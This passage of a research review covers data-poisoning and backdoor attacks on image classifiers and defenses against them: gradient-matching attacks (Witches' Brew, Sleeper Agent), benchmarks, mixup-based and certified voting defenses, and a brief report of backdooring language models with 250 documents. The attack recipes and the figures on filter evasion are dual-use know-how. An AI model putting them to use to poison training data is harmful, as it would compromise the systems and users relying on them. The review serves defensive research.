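In all these comparisons, Hayase and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned. A real defender doesn't know how many are poisoned. Someone who expects 100 poisoned images when there are 250 will remove 150 images, leaving at least 100 poisoned ones. That may well be enough for a working backdoor, since the one-pixel attack succeeded 33.1% of the time with only 62.

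Overestimating the number of poisoned images is safer but discards more clean ones. With spectral signatures, a defender who allows for 1,000 poisoned images per class in CIFAR-10 would remove 1,500 from each class, or 15,000 in total, about 30% of the training set, even if none were poisoned. Activation clustering doesn't need an exact number, but its size test needs an upper limit, and its silhouette test assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned.

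### How researchers test backdoor defenses

Both filters did best in their inventors' own experiments, a common problem in the field. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much larger and more realistic set of photographs. Most tests used dirty-label attacks with visible triggers. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense, and only about 5% reported the defense's running time.

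Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments. They repeated one attack ten times with 0.5% of the training set poisoned, and the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defenses. This variation is a reason for caution about single results, such as the rise from 62.7% to 83.4% after spectral signatures removed only clean images.

Spectral signatures did badly in these experiments. On CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate after filtering was 41.4% when 0.5% of the training set was poisoned, 63.5% at 1%, 79.6% at 5% and 95.3% at 20%. Abad and colleagues measure poison as a share of the whole training set, which helps explain why their results differ from those in *SPECTRE*, where the filter did better with more poison. Each class of CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images, so in a dirty-label attack with one target class, a rate of 1% adds about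 500 poisoned images to that class, as many as there are clean ones. A rate of 5% adds about 2,500, five times the number of clean images.

The proof behind spectral signatures requires poison to be less than half of the class, so the failures at 5% and 20% lie outside what Tran and colleagues claimed. The result at 0.5% is more damaging, because poison makes up only about a third of the target class at that rate. At 5%, a defender could notice the attack without a filter by counting the labels, since one class would have about 3,000 images and the others about 500. Abad and colleagues also used each defense's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some defenses look worse than they are.

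## What did GARD-funded researchers find about attacks and defenses?

A group centred on the University of Maryland published four papers that acknowledge GARD funding: two on new poisoning attacks, one on a benchmark and one on a defense. The two attacks, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent, are a problem for activation clustering and spectral signatures because those filters catch poisoned images only if they stand out from clean ones.

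### How gradient matching works

Suppose an attacker wants a security system that classifies luggage photos to label one particular bag as safe. The direct method is to add a photo of that bag to the training data with the label "safe", but a person checking the data might notice. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) achieved the same effect using only correctly labelled images.

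A network learns in small steps, and at each one the training algorithm calculates the gradient of the error, which shows how to change the weights to reduce it. In gradient matching, the attacker makes faint changes to photos of bags that really are safe until the photos, taken together, push the weights in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled photo would. Ordinary training on them then teaches the network the mistake.

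Let g₁ be the gradient for the attacker's photo with the wrong label, and g₂ the sum of the gradients for the altered training images with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

B = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The attack has five steps:

1. Train a network on clean data, or download one, and freeze its weights.
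2. Choose some training images from the target class.
3. Add a small random change to each image.
4. Adjust these changes 250 times to reduce B, without moving any pixel value beyond a fixed limit.
5. Repeat from eight random starts and keep the images with the lowest B.

The victim then trains a new network from scratch. Geiping and colleagues proved that, if the network's error varies smoothly and the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, each sufficiently small training step also reduces the attacker's error. The proof assumes that the gradients stay aligned, but the attacker aligns them for only one set of weights. In an experiment, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but became negative on clean data.

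Most developers randomly crop and flip images during training, which can disrupt the faint changes. In one test, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91.25% when the attacker applied random crops and flips in step 4 as well.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials when 1% of the training set (500 images) was poisoned and each pixel value could change by at most 16 steps. Clean accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the training set poisoned (about 640 of 1.28 million images) and a limit of 8 steps. Preparing those images took less than four hours on one graphics processor. The team estimated that an earlier attack, MetaPoison, would have needed over 500 days.

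Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains networks without revealing their design. The attacker's label was the top answer in one of five runs and among the top five answers in every run. They allowed larger changes in this test, up to 32 steps.

All these figures are for a single chosen image. With four chosen images and the same 500 poisoned ones, the average success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 36%.

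An outlier filter did little better than chance at finding poisoned images. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, 40% of the target class, and had the filter remove 500 images from that class. The filter caught 248 poisoned images, and removing 500 at random would have caught 200 on average.

### From one image to a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) used gradient matching to plant a backdoor. The attacker averages the gradient g₁ over many source-class images, each with the trigger pasted on and labelled as the target class. The altered training images come from the target class and never contain the trigger, so searching the data for a strange patch won't reveal the attack.

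Two additions raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.0% to 85.3% with 500 poisoned images. The attacker poisons the images with the largest gradients, which affect training most, and retrains their own network on the poisoned data four times while preparing the changes to the images. Using both, the attack succeeded 72.5% of the time with 250 poisoned images and 24.7% with 50, which is 1% of the target class.

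The attack is weaker when the attacker doesn't know what kind of network the victim will use. Poison made with one kind of network worked about 30% of the time on two other kinds. Poison made with several kinds, not including the victim's, worked between 42% and 63% of the time. Results also varied greatly between pairs of classes.

Souri and colleagues tested several defenses against 500 poisoned images:

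| Defense | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Activation clustering | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| DP-SGD (adds noise to the gradients in training) | 13.1% | 70.0% |
| Mixup (averages training images) | 69.8% | 91.3% |
| STRIP (rejects suspicious inputs at test time) | 62.7% | 92.2% |

Spectral signatures more than halved the success rate, to 37%, so gradient matching doesn't hide poison from every filter, but the attack is still a serious threat. Activation clustering and DP-SGD reduced the success rate further, but only by making the classifier much less accurate. Its errors rose from about 8 per 100 clean images to 28 or 30.

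DARPA had barred GARD's performers from developing new attacks to advance their own research, and both of these attacks were new. In the explanations on record, Souri and colleagues hoped their attack would lead to stronger defenses and make practitioners more careful, and Geiping and colleagues released their poisoned images partly to help people develop defenses. Both papers also list other funders, so it's unclear how much of the attack work GARD paid for. The programme still benefited, because Armory could now test filters on poison that was much harder to spot.

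### Do poisoning attacks work outside their inventors' experiments?

Many earlier attacks were fragile. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) first reproduced four of them under roughly their original conditions. They then built a benchmark with randomly chosen classes and images, standard training methods, and changes of at most 8 steps to each pixel value. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10. In the transfer-learning test, the victim takes a network already trained on other data, which the attacker knows, and trains only its last layer on the poisoned data.

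| Attack | Original conditions | Benchmark, transfer learning | Benchmark, training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26.0% |

Feature collision and convex polytope are attacks without a trigger. They alter training images so that the network's internal features for those images match or surround the features of an image the attacker chose. Small changes to the experiment made both attacks much less successful. Using a more common training algorithm and random crops and flips cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 51% and convex polytope's from 88% to 19%. Flipping the chosen image left to right cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, which is a problem for an attacker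 who wants to hide a real car or bag that cameras will see from many angles.

Armory's version of the clean-label backdoor may still be harmful despite the attack's low benchmark scores. The benchmark also applies the 8-step limit to the trigger, making it very faint, and allows 500 poisoned images (10% of a class) in the from-scratch test. Armory's traffic-sign scenario allows a clearly visible trigger and poisons a larger share of the class.

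Witches' Brew was the clear exception on CIFAR-10, but its 26% success rate is an average over three kinds of network. It succeeded 45% of the time on the kind the attacker had used to make the poison, and 25% and 8% of the time on the other two.

### Diluting the poison

The Maryland group's own defense, DP-InstaHide (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), combines mixup with random noise to weaken the effect of poisoned images without trying to find them. In four-way mixup, the network trains on averages of four images and their labels, so one cat and three dogs become a blurred picture labelled 25% cat and 75% dog. A change of 16 steps to a pixel in one image shrinks to 4 steps in the average.

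The "DP" stands for differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training example can affect the result. If D and D′ are datasets that differ by one example, and M is the random process that mixes the images and adds noise, then for any set of outcomes U:

P[M(D) ∈ U] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ U]

A smaller ε means each example has less influence. Borgnia and colleagues proved that ε ≤ T/(kσ), where T is the number of mixed images, k is the number of originals in each, and σ is the scale of the noise relative to the spread of the data. Using four originals per mixed image instead of one therefore cuts this bound to a quarter.

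But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned images grows. If the datasets differ by 500 examples, the factor e^ε becomes e^(500ε), which is about 5 × 10²¹ even when ε is 0.1. The proof therefore guarantees little against an attack with 500 poisoned images, and the evidence for the defense is mainly experimental.

A short precursor, *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020), reports how much clean accuracy drops under several ways of altering training images, without the added noise. The attack is Witches' Brew with 500 poisoned images. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and prepares the poison accordingly.

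| Training method | Success, ordinary attacker | Success, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Two-way mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| DP-SGD, stronger noise | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. MaxUp makes several copies of each image, here with random patches blacked out, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. The two strongest of these methods, four-way mixup and MaxUp, lower accuracy on clean images by about 5 and 6 points, although the paper's title says there is no accuracy tradeoff. Each attack success rate comes from only 20 runs, so 5% means one success. In the later paper, adding enough noise to MaxUp stopped the adaptive attack completely.

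For comparison, Borgnia and colleagues found that Witches' Brew succeeded 95% of the time after spectral signatures and 30% after activation clustering.

Against a simple backdoor in 10% of the target class, CutMix reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 7.0% and raised clean accuracy from 94.3% to 95.1%, while neither filter made much difference. But mixup barely weakened Sleeper Agent, so a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on one of these methods alone.

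### Separating data that doesn't help

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) also uses filtering, but doesn't look for outliers. The three MIT researchers acknowledge a DARPA award, HR001120C0015, without naming the programme. The award appears from its number to date from fiscal 2020, when GARD's research began, but that isn't enough to confirm that GARD funded the work.

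The idea is that learning to recognise ordinary stop signs doesn't help a network learn that a stop sign with a Post-it is a speed limit sign, or vice versa. Researchers can test whether group T helps with group S by training a network on a random part of both and measuring its error on S. If the error is no lower than after training on part of S alone, T is incompatible with S. Jin and colleagues proved that if the clean and poisoned data are strictly incompatible, the group with the lowest error after training on part of itself contains only clean or only poisoned data.

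Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the method approximates the search. It trains the network on a random part of the data, keeps the examples the network fits best, and repeats with a smaller and smaller selection. It then sets the resulting group aside and starts again on the rest.

Next, the method trains a network on each group, and the networks vote on which groups to keep. A network votes for a group if its predictions match more than half of the group's labels, and its vote is weighted by the size of the group it trained on. The method keeps a group if its weighted votes add up to more than half the size of the dataset. The method therefore depends on most of the data being clean.

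Jin and colleagues tested the method on 165 combinations of dataset, attack and poison rate. They counted a defense as successful if the trigger changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice less than 1% of the time. The method succeeded in 134 cases: 50 of 55 when the attacker poisoned 5% of the source class, 48 at 10%, and 36 at 20%. These poison rates are for the most common type of attack in the tests. On a standard dirty-label backdoor, the method succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, while the best of three other defenses, which included both of ART's filters, succeeded in 5. Clean accuracy fell from about 93% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at about 94% on traffic signs.

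The defence did worse with larger triggers on CIFAR-10, such as a copyright sign, where it succeeded in 12 of 24 cases. The main experiments also leave out gradient matching, an attack that could be a harder test. A faintly altered photo of a dog probably still helps a network recognise dogs, so such poison may be compatible with clean data.

### Defense by majority vote

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given prediction. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed one based on voting. They also worked at Maryland, but it's uncertain whether GARD funded this research.

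The method divides the training set into k parts by a fixed rule that depends only on each example's content. It trains a separate network on each part, and the networks vote on every test image. Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

Suppose 100 networks classify a sign, and 61 vote for "stop sign", 30 for "speed limit" and 9 for "yield". Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead by two. After 15 such changes the count is 46 to 45, and "stop sign" still wins. A sixteenth could reverse the result. So the prediction is safe against any 15 additions or removals, however clever the attacker. In general, if n₁ is the winner's vote and n₂ the runner-up's, the number is

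⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. (With more than two classes, the defender uses whichever rival gives the lowest result.) Altering an existing image counts as removing one example and adding another, so 15 additions or removals cover only 7 altered images.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against the addition or removal of over 500 training images on MNIST, 20 on traffic signs and 9 on CIFAR-10. Altering an image counts as one removal and one addition, so the CIFAR-10 guarantee covers four altered images, while Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent usually alter 500. The proof can't rule out larger attacks, but that doesn't mean they would succeed.

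The guarantee reduces accuracy because each network trains on only a fraction of the data. If CIFAR-10 were split into 250 parts, each network would train on only 200 images. On MNIST, where ordinary networks are right more than 99% of the time, a variant designed for false labels tolerated over 600 of them while keeping accuracy above 93%.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger alone wouldn't fool a network trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training example in several networks. Jin and colleagues cite that method as the state of the art at the time; it certified 16% of CIFAR-10 test images against 50 poisoned training images.

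Defenses against poisoning may have little room to improve except through better learning from small datasets. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best learning method needs n clean examples for a task, the number of poisoned examples that a dataset of N examples can tolerate is roughly proportional to N/n. If this is right, voting among networks that learn efficiently is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

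### Does a larger dataset need more poison?

Most of these papers give poison rates as percentages, but a percentage is a poor measure of how hard an attack is. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and varied the size of the dataset. Success rates changed, with no consistent trend across the attacks.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the result may not carry over to more complex behaviour.

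The results for Witches' Brew fit this pattern. The attack needed to poison 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.05% of ImageNet for broadly similar success. Those rates amount to 500 and about 640 images, although ImageNet is roughly 25 times larger. The two tests used different images and pixel limits, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The language-model result need not contradict the lethal dose conjecture, under which a larger dataset can tolerate more poison, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defense and the language models were trained in the ordinary way. Extra clean data may protect a model only if the training method limits the influence of each example. Voting does this, but for language models it would mean training many separate models, each on a small share of the text.
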